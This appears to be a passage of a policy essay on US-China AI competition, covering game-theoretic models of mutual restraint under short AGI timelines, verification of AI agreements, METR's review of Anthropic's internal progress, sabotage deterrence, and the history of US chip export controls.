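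These doubts lead Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to change the payoffs in their initial prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They also lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

With those numbers, though, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Even slight doubt about the rival therefore makes racing the better choice. Restraint is the better choice only if racing alone is worth less than 3, either because the dangers are greater or because the other side can impose a penalty.

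### If AI speeds up weapons research

Fearon's argument depends on defenders having time to respond. Pruet and colleagues describe a world in which they might not. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Before the last one was deployed, the technology for finding them would already be decades beyond what planners expected at the end of the submarines' service lives.

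This scenario is based on real research. Better superconductors could make sensors more practical for detecting the magnetic traces of a submarine's hull, and researchers are using AI to look for such materials. Pruet and colleagues had no confirmed breakthrough to report in February 2026 and don't predict one. They claim that nobody can yet say how much AI will speed up military science.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also less confident than Fearon about nuclear deterrence. They think AI could help locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could disable command systems very quickly. A government might even lose confidence in its deterrent because it wrongly believed its rival had these capabilities.

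Fearon's best answer is that faster research doesn't remove the delays in building and using weapons. A country that invented a new sensor would still have to make it in large numbers, place it across the oceans and connect it to weapons that worked. Meanwhile, its rival could hide its submarines elsewhere. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

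This answer is convincing if the two countries' AI is at a similar level, because both can then speed up their research. It is less convincing if one country is several years ahead and can also automate its factories. The pace of change also affects the danger of war. Pruet and colleagues argue that the country behind has a stronger reason to strike first if AI's military benefits come abruptly, but has more to lose by attacking than by waiting if they come gradually.

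Fearon has the stronger argument about a reliable disarming strike, but neither side of the debate can rule out the other's view. A government therefore has to allow for the possibility that the rivalry will outlast AGI as well as the possibility that AGI will end it.

### A change of stakes

The earlier calculation assumed that AGI ends the rivalry when it arrives. Suppose instead that a share *k* of the value of later dealings survives. This could mean that the rivalry has a chance *k* of continuing as before, or that it certainly continues but matters only *k* times as much. With a discount rate *r* and a hazard rate λ, a payoff in year *t* is now worth

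e^(−*rt*) × [e^(−λ*t*) + *k*(1 − e^(−λ*t*))]

of the same payoff today. The first term in the brackets is the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then, and the second is the chance that it has, multiplied by what survives. If *k* is zero, this is the earlier formula. If *k* is one, the date of AGI makes no difference.

A country that cheats gains *T* − *R* a year until its rival responds, and loses *R* − *P* a year afterwards. The deal holds if the period before the response accounts for no more than (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*) of the total weight of the future. With the earlier payoffs of *T* = 20, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, that limit is 2/19, or about 11%. The table uses those payoffs, a discount rate of 5% a year, and an expected wait of three years for AGI.

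| Share of later value that survives AGI (*k*) | Value today of a reward of 100 in year ten | Longest lag the deal can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 2 | 3.5 months |
| **10%** | 8 | 6 months |
| **25%** | 17 | 10 months |
| **50%** | 31 | 16 months |
| **100%** | 61 | 27 months |
| **200%** | 119 | 37 months |

If an official sees a one-in-four chance that the rivalry will survive AGI, the deal can tolerate a lag nearly three times as long as if AGI were certain to end the rivalry for good. The bottom row assumes that AGI makes the economy so much larger that later dealings matter twice as much. In that case, a near date for AGI makes the deal easier to keep than if AGI were never coming.

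This works only if governments are patient. At the 25% annual discount rate considered earlier, a surviving share of one-quarter lengthens the tolerable lag only from 2.3 months to 3.1 months.

The table also leaves out the prize for being first, which cheating makes a country more likely to win. A rival that survives can also limit that prize. In Abraham and colleagues' model, suppose a country that holds back against a racing rival has a 30% chance of being first, and the shared loss from racing is 10. Accelerating alone then benefits a country when AGI arrives only if first place is worth over 50 more than second. If the loser's nuclear weapons keep the difference below 50, a single round becomes a coordination game.

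### Competing for markets

A lasting rivalry makes a deal easier to enforce, but it doesn't give either country a reason to want one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no "GDP race", because economic growth has no finish line and a country that falls behind can catch up later. But countries can still compete hard for growth. If Ding is right, the United States and China will spend decades competing to get AI into factories, offices and export markets. According to Chan (2026), Chinese policymakers already put this contest ahead of AGI.

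In that contest, a country could lose out every year it holds back, and a long wait for AGI can then weaken restraint, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. The threat of retaliation can reverse this effect, but only if both countries are better off when both hold back than when both race. That may not be true of commercial AI, where faster progress could make both countries richer.

People who see AI as a normal technology may therefore oppose both a race and a pause. Narayanan told the podcast Capitalisn't that talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI is "deeply misguided". But he and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse.

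Fearon sees more room for a deal on terrorism. He expects AGI to harm security most by helping individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, which would threaten both countries whichever is ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated for similar reasons to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He warns that limiting the spread of AI would be harder, because wide access to the same tools could bring enormous scientific benefits. Such a deal would limit who can use dangerous capabilities, but could leave both countries free to build AI as fast as they liked.

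## Whether cheating can be caught and punished in the time left

Unlike a deal on terrorism, a deal to slow AI down would require each country to know how fast the other is building. Whether such a deal works depends more on how many chances each side gets to notice a breach and respond than on how many years remain before AGI.

Suppose inspectors review each country's data centres at regular intervals, and each review has an even chance of exposing a secret project. If AGI is three years away and the reviews are six months apart, a project that starts now has less than a 2% chance of getting through all six. If AGI is ten years away but the reviews are five years apart, it has a one-in-four chance of getting through both. The deal with the nearer date is safer because inspectors get more chances to catch the project. Likewise, the earlier condition for a tolerable lag requires that, with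 a strong temptation to cheat (*T* = 20), the expected wait for AGI be at least nine times the detection lag, however long the wait is.

Real inspectors would do worse than this, because a site they miss once will be easy to miss again. Frequent reviews also produce more false alarms. If each review has a 5% chance of leading to a false accusation, six reviews have about a one-in-four chance of leading to at least one. If the two countries respond to any accusation by racing permanently, a false one would end a deal that both had kept. They could give the accused country time to explain, but that would lengthen the lag in responding to real cheating.

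### How far a cheater gets

METR's latest estimate is that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The table shows what a country would gain by secretly continuing at that pace, or at half of it, while its rival makes no progress.

| Time until the other side responds | Doublings at the current pace | Growth in task length | Growth at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
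| **3 months** | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| **6 months** | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| **1 year** | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| **2 years** | 6.7 | 100 times | 10 times |

When progress doubles in speed, inspectors have to work twice as fast to hold a cheater to the same gain.

The figures probably overstate what a secret project could do. It would have fewer chips and researchers than an open one, and AI that completes tasks ten times as long doesn't make a country ten times as strong. But if the cheater's AI became able to run most AI research, progress might speed up again, and the table would then understate the gain.

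### What outsiders can see

Satellites and spies can show roughly how much computing equipment and power supply a rival is building. They can't reliably show what the computers are doing, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School. In its *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, lists three things that governments would need to know: where the AI chips are, how countries use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. Satellites help mainly with locating the chips.

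Most verification proposals start from chips, because chips are physical objects and much easier to control than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six verification methods and divides the work into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared computing produced the models it declares, and that those models follow the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared computing, whether in known data centres, in hidden ones, or on chips scattered over many sites.

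| Method | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; countries may have to replace insecure chips |
| **Network taps** | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
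| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report breaches | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews with staff** | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| **National intelligence** | Each country spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The last three need little new technology, so countries could start using them soon. The first three will probably remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but better algorithms could let smaller projects reach the same capability. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 20,000 chips today would take about 2,200 in two years and about 740 in three. A cap would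 then have to fall every year to keep prohibiting the same capability.

Governments that cheat might also spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) assume in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

### How long a working system would take

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though they write that a few years might be enough. They take into account rapid progress in algorithms and developers who spread training over many small sites. Verification still lacks purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a data centre that both countries have vetted. Agreements that require less inspection could start sooner. They rate a project in which countries pool AI resources as verifiable now.

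By April 2026 some of the verification tools worked on a small scale. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without any of them revealing its data to the others. The demonstration relied on a family of techniques that includes confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a computation secret while it runs. Nvidia's newer AI chips support confidential computing. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break it.

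A version for great powers would need more steps. A country would run its AI work on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify a set of data without revealing it. It would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both countries guard, where the codes would show whether it had brought the real data. Inspectors would run their tests there, and only the results would leave the building. They could also keep their tests secret so that the country couldn't train its models just to pass them. Harack expects a fuller system to take "a few years of research, engineering, and policymaking".

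An official who expects AGI in three years has to ask whether it will arrive before the system is ready. The table gives the chance that it won't, using the same constant hazard rates as before.

| Time to build the system | AGI expected in 3 years | AGI expected in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | 72% | 95% |
| **3 years** | 37% | 86% |
| **5 years** | 19% | 78% |

These odds assume that nothing slows AI progress in the meantime. An early, weakly verified pause would improve them, and the two countries could rely on intelligence and whistleblowers until better tools were ready. This would be easier if they began with a rule that is simple to check, such as a shutdown of data centres. An idle data centre draws much less power than a busy one, so inspectors could confirm a shutdown without knowing anything about the software. But a shutdown would also stop the commercial services that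 run in the same buildings.

A treaty could also treat any refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a breach, as nuclear non-proliferation rules in effect do. The other country could then respond without first finding the secret project. Baker and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as evidence that politics can move quickly. A crisis might produce the political will in weeks, but engineers would still have to make the monitoring devices and install them in China and the United States.

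*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay by developers of verification tools, argues that these tools would let both countries pace AI without naive trust. The technical case for this is good. The argument is weakest on whether the tools can be ready in time, which becomes less likely with each year that neither government funds the work.

### The dead zone

Better tools might not be enough. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine systems closely to tell them apart. But AI also runs through the whole economy and the armed forces, so a close examination would expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. An inspector inside a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learns little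 about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a poor model for AI.

A cap on all large training runs avoids part of this problem. Inspectors needn't work out what a run is for, because one that is too big is a breach whether a bank or an army ordered it. They would still need access to military data centres, though, which neither country would like. Harack's neutral data centre is meant to let a country prove that it complied without exposing its secrets. If it works, AI leaves the dead zone that Vaynman and Volpe describe, but AI stays there for as long as the data centre can't withstand American or Chinese hackers.

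Their own proposal is an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate chips and networks, and require them to keep records of how they reach decisions. Audits would check compliance. Countries outside the group would have to adopt the same standards to get advanced military AI from members, much as buyers of civilian nuclear technology must accept safeguards.

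Rockets show how policy can separate two uses of one technology. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while their space programmes kept launchers above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads. These choices made the two easy to tell apart, though nobody made them to help inspectors.

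Companies might join a cartel for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because firms outside it risked losing as much as $600 million a year in sales. Governments buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the standards.

The cartel would make later limits on particular weapons easier, but it would do little to slow AGI. A commercial lab could build AGI without any military label and then hand it to the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that AGI arrives in the early to mid-2030s, that the great powers reach each milestone at about the same time, and that breakthroughs become public. They acknowledge that no agreement will hold if a country can keep a secret lead for long, or if even a short lead is worth too much. People who expect a sudden and final victory in 2028 reject most of these assumptions,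 and events in 2026 have weakened the assumption that breakthroughs become public.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills draws on more than two dozen sources, who describe debates inside the companies over whether to stop releasing their best models altogether. A rival that judged American progress by released models would therefore underestimate it.

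METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence of what such a rival would miss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

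When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress was steady apart from one sudden jump. That argument fails when the internal models are included.

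Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

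Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Vaynman and Volpe describe, and it arose even with an American nonprofit that the company had invited in. Anthropic would have much more reason to keep the same data from a Chinese inspector.

Even with this access, METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3x or 3x. Their work also took eleven weeks, long enough for time horizons to grow by about 60% at the current pace. Inspectors could check a cap on computing more easily than the pace of research, because they can count chips. But some of the pacing proposals would limit how fast AI improves, and checking that would require the kind of judgement METR found difficult.

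The gap between internal and public models may well widen. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that releasing a model takes work on safeguards, legal questions and features for ordinary users, which slows a company's own research. The company may also earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. And when progress speeds up, the same delay between internal and public models means a larger difference in ability.

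Patel proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. This would give Beijing a fairly current view of American AI without inspectors. Patel suggests that the released models could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals couldn't use them to catch up. Washington would learn nothing about Chinese labs from this rule unless Beijing imposed it too.

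### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

Some strategists would rather not depend on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a standoff based on threats of sabotage. A state that saw a dangerous project could start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

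Unlike reciprocal restraint, this kind of deterrence works on a short horizon, however little either side cares about year ten.

The threat of a strike still depends on detection. A rival can see a large data centre, but the decisive progress may be in an unreleased model inside it. A government that waits for proof might act too late, and one that attacks any large data centre will hit projects that threaten nobody. It can wait while it still has several more chances to look, but at the last chance it has to act on what it knows. If falling permanently behind would be ten times as bad as the consequences of a strike, and a strike would certainly work, then a 10% suspicion is enough to justify one. Short timelines bring that last chance closer, which makes the threat more believable and a mistaken attack more likely.

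In the RAND collection, Mueller sorts the ways to avert such attacks into three groups.

A country can protect its data centres by defending, hiding or hardening them, or by building enough spares that no single loss matters. It can also preempt an attack by striking the attacker's weapons first, at the risk of starting a major war. Most of the expense comes at the beginning, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender left exposed. This approach needs no promises from the other side, but it takes time, and a government that expects AGI in three years may not finish the work before then.

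It can **threaten and respond**, which is cheaper for a country that already has strong armed forces. A threat to hit the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough, since a country that is losing the race might accept losing its own data centres to destroy the leader's. Larger threats are harder to believe. Nuclear weapons probably deter massive strikes on American or Chinese infrastructure, but nobody can know in advance how small an attack must be to avoid a nuclear response.

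A country can also **reassure and reward** its rival by sharing technology, being open about its plans, or leaving its AI industry deliberately vulnerable. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that a country can withdraw its favours. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, so this approach has the same weakness as reciprocal restraint if AGI will soon end the rivalry.

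Governments will probably combine these approaches, but some conflict. A country can't make its data centres hard to attack and also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Remote sites make sabotage less likely to lead to war, but also easier for a rival to order. Mueller notes that a country could instead place likely targets near civilians, to convince an attacker that a strike would escalate.

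### Three objections

Mueller thinks full-scale wars between great powers remain the easiest kind to deter, because the harm they would do is obvious. A small attack, such as one on a data centre, looks safer but could escalate into a war that neither side wanted.

Sabotage can also be difficult to trace. A missile strike is hard to disown, but a country whose training run fails may not know whether a rival, an employee or a faulty chip caused it. A country can't deter sabotage by threatening retaliation if it can't tell whom to punish. The attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage, which would limit the problem. Mueller thinks better tools for tracing attacks are worth having under any strategy, because they help the defender without threatening anyone.

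The temptation to strike early worries people who otherwise disagree about timelines. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and can imagine China's leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose a decisive race. Their beliefs about AGI would matter even if they were wrong. Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the collection, argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when each side is guessing what the other has. If so, a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage, also in the collection, argues that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and the hidden models of 2026 suggest that faster progress can come with less of it.

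Mueller replies to the gloomier versions that deterrence usually works and that leaders rarely take very large risks knowingly. China may not want to attack. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can, and count on using the technology better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mostly on protection and aims to keep as many options as possible open for American leaders, whoever gets to AGI first. It doesn't depend on a correct forecast or a trustworthy rival, and it gives a rival less reason to strike early if the rival expects an attack to achieve little. It also weakens Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a country whose AI industry can survive sabotage can race without fearing it. But the defences still have to be in place before the weapons they are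 meant to stop.

### What would settle the question

A realistic exercise could measure the detection lag directly. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a working data centre, and another would try to find it with current tools. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and adversarial tests of this kind. For a deal made three years before AGI, with a strong temptation to cheat, the limit on the lag is about four months. The deal would fail if inspectors regularly needed eight months, but if they needed three weeks, the case that short timelines make restraint futile would be much weaker.

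The exercise would also need to find out how small a dangerous project can be. Reliably catching a training run on 20,000 chips would help little if 700 chips at a dozen sites can do the same work. Researchers can test this openly by training models across scattered sites and measuring the loss in efficiency.

Evidence about sabotage is harder to get, because governments keep their best knowledge of cyberattacks secret. Useful evidence would show how long past victims took to identify the attacker and how long attacks delayed large computing projects. If an attack delays a project by only a few weeks, the threat of one won't deter a country that expects to win.

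More assessments like METR's would show whether the gap between internal and public models is growing, especially if governments could read the parts that Anthropic removed. But the US government would learn nothing about the Chinese government's secret projects from another assessment of Anthropic. An assessment of a leading Chinese lab, on the same terms and by people both governments trusted, would be a much better test of whether the two countries can check on each other.

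## Whether the belief has shaped policy in Washington

Washington will probably not pay for such tests, or offer Beijing a deal, unless its officials take AGI forecasts seriously. Their statements about AGI are weak evidence that they do, since they can mention it while doing what they would have done anyway. Better evidence would be a decision they would have made differently if they thought AGI was twenty years away.

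### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history in the Cairo Review, traces the controls to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware it runs on. The idea began among AI safety researchers who worried about anyone misusing AI. According to this history, it became a policy aimed at China in 2021 and 2022, partly out of fear that China would reach AGI first.

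Ben Buchanan, one of a small group in the White House who pushed for the controls, gave a different account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. He said that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The administration had justified them by citing the chips' uses in nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other areas. Buchanan's own conviction came from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and from the "scaling laws", research showing that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power. In the summer of 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, he argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power.

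This was a belief about what drives AI progress, and someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have shared it. But Buchanan's defence does not rule out the influence of AGI, because people thinking about AGI can create a policy that also makes sense without it. Buchanan told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in a March 2025 interview, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office.

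The order of events also counts against short timelines as the main cause. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and short timelines spread among senior officials after that, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Officials were already considering AGI as a contingency, though. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, organised a planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, possibly up to the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

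The details of the controls are harder to interpret. A government that expected AGI in three years would worry most about finished chips, because a new chip factory takes years to become useful. The administration did restrict chips more tightly than chipmaking equipment, and by one measure equipment exports to China doubled after the controls. But Buchanan, who wishes Washington had been tougher, blames diplomacy for this. Washington chose to negotiate with the Dutch and the Japanese, whose companies make much of the equipment, rather than impose a blanket ban.

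### A possibility to plan for

Short timelines appear more clearly in Sullivan's later statements. Three days before leaving office in January 2025, he warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He was more careful that summer on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he called AGI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for, but was not certain of it even by 2030. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI begins to improve itself within a few years, and sent it to many people. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others had doubts.

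Sullivan accepted that AGI might arrive early, but he did not think it would end the rivalry. He expected the two countries to live alongside each other as major powers indefinitely, and he thought "managed competition" could survive even very powerful AI. He was also sceptical of any grand bargain, because he expected both countries to keep competing whatever they signed.

The Biden administration's record on restraint was modest. It opened a dialogue with China on AI risk. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Neither step limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

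The Biden administration also did not race as hard as it could have. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) wrote its *AGI Memo* (2025) for the incoming Trump team two months after the Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project. In it, SCSP complained that the United States had no named national AGI programme and that Biden had preferred "pilot programs" to moonshots. If short timelines changed what the Biden White House did, the change shows mainly in how hard it worked to keep chips from China.

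Sullivan later tried to separate the assumptions behind such choices in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article he wrote with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems in government. The article describes eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The value of export controls varies widely among the four worlds where China is racing.

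| | Hard to catch up | Easy to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is achievable** | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them | Controls buy time, but chip controls are useless if China has good chips of its own |
| **AI levels off** | Controls still slow China, but should not get in the way of American sales elsewhere | Controls help little and could even hurt the spread of American technology |

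Sullivan and Feldman call a mutual restraint agreement plausible but fragile in the top left world, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. They think a deal might be more viable in the top right world, where both governments would see how easily dangerous AI could spread. If China were not racing and could not catch up quickly, the United States could slow down by itself.

None of the three questions is about when superintelligence arrives. This omission matters for export controls, because how easily China can catch up depends on how much time it has.

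### Why a short horizon favours denial

A ban on chip sales slows China at once, but it also forces Chinese developers to buy from Chinese chipmakers, who can use the money to improve. That improvement builds up over years, so the case for a ban depends on whether the next few years matter more than later ones.

Suppose American sales would give China 100 units of new computing power a year. A ban cuts this to the 40 units that Chinese factories can make, but their output then rises by 15 units a year. If sales continue, Chinese buyers choose American chips and China's own chip industry never grows much. Each chip lasts four years, and the table leaves out chips that China already owns.

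| End of year | China's computing power with sales | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 40 |
| **3** | 300 | 165 |
| **5** | 400 | 310 |
| **7** | 400 | 430 |
| **10** | 400 | 610 |

The ban leaves China behind for six years and ahead from the seventh. With the constant hazard rates used earlier, the chance that AGI arrives within those six years is 86% if officials expect it in three years and 26% if they expect it in twenty. An official with the shorter timeline can therefore see the ban as an obvious success, while one with the longer timeline can see it as a long-term blunder.

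The result depends heavily on how much the ban speeds up Chinese chipmaking. In the example, China's yearly shortfall shrinks by 15 units a year and is gone by year five. If it shrank by only 5 a year, it would last until year 13. That could happen if controls on equipment held the factories back, or if Beijing would have expanded them anyway. China was supporting its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can't account for all of its growth.

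Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, made the same point to Sullivan. He expected the controls to limit Chinese AI through the *AI 2027* timeline, but was much less sure about them if AGI had not arrived by 2030, since China might build a chip industry in five years. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the controls with Buchanan, has since spoken for Anthropic in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, and called hardware America's advantage "for the next several years". Buchanan describes the lead in computing power as a way to gain time, and thinks the United States gets no credit for a lead it fails to use.

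Washington could also offer Beijing chips in return for restraint. In the example, lifting the ban is worth 60 units a year to China at first and nothing by year five. An official who hopes to trade chips for a cap on training would therefore need to make the offer early, whatever date they expect for AGI.

### Racing without short timelines

The Trump administration also talks of a race with China, but several of its senior officials have rejected the idea that AGI is near. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, the plan calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. It also discourages states from regulating AI.

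Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The progress of 2026 has made "effectively proven wrong" look premature. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan, similarly said in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) that Trump's officials think like people in Silicon Valley and want to build global ecosystems around American chips.

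This race is a contest for markets, so expecting AGI to be far off does nothing to make it less intense. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is also compatible with almost any timeline, because it is about the value of winning rather than when AGI will arrive.

The administration has gone back and forth on chip controls. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In May it withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which was meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining restricted chips anywhere in the world. By the summer it had reversed the H20 ban. Sullivan liked much of the Action Plan, but complained that the administration wasn't keeping the plan's promise to deny China advanced computing. In January 2026 The Verge asked him about the consequences of Trump's reversal.

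A belief that AGI is far off could justify chip sales to China. Sacks has argued that the United States should let Chinese AI run on American chips rather than give China a reason to build its own, an argument that matches the bottom half of the table above. But nothing suggests that officials' forecasts changed between the ban on the H20 and its reversal a few months later. Trade talks and Nvidia's objections more likely explain the timing.

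### The restrictions of 2026

Policy tightened again in 2026. Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, said on ChinaTalk that in June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to one of its models. The department did so even though the administration was not enforcing the controls on models it had inherited from Biden. The letter dealt with a model that already existed, so it is weak evidence of when officials expect AGI.

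On November 16, the department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese customers from remotely using chips in foreign data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. These are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

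Although the rule came eleven days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the Journal called it "long-awaited" and saw it as a sign of how "the Jensen Huang saga" was influencing policy. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026) also ties the rule to the scandal around Nvidia. Members of Congress are looking into whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips that involved the company. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

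The administration has returned to some of the aims of Biden's withdrawn framework, apparently without adopting the view of AGI that some of his officials held. Washington's reasons may matter less to Beijing than the rule. A Chinese official who sees Washington cutting off access to rented chips could easily conclude that the Americans think AGI is close.

### An exercise with AGI a year away

RAND has tried to find out what officials would do if they believed AGI was near. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and that it wanted direct government support.

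According to RAND's report on a sister scenario, players in this series of exercises act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's most senior security officials. Rich Girven of RAND describes the players across the series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. He counted more than 1,400 player hours over 52 sessions of about two hours each, or roughly 13 people a session.

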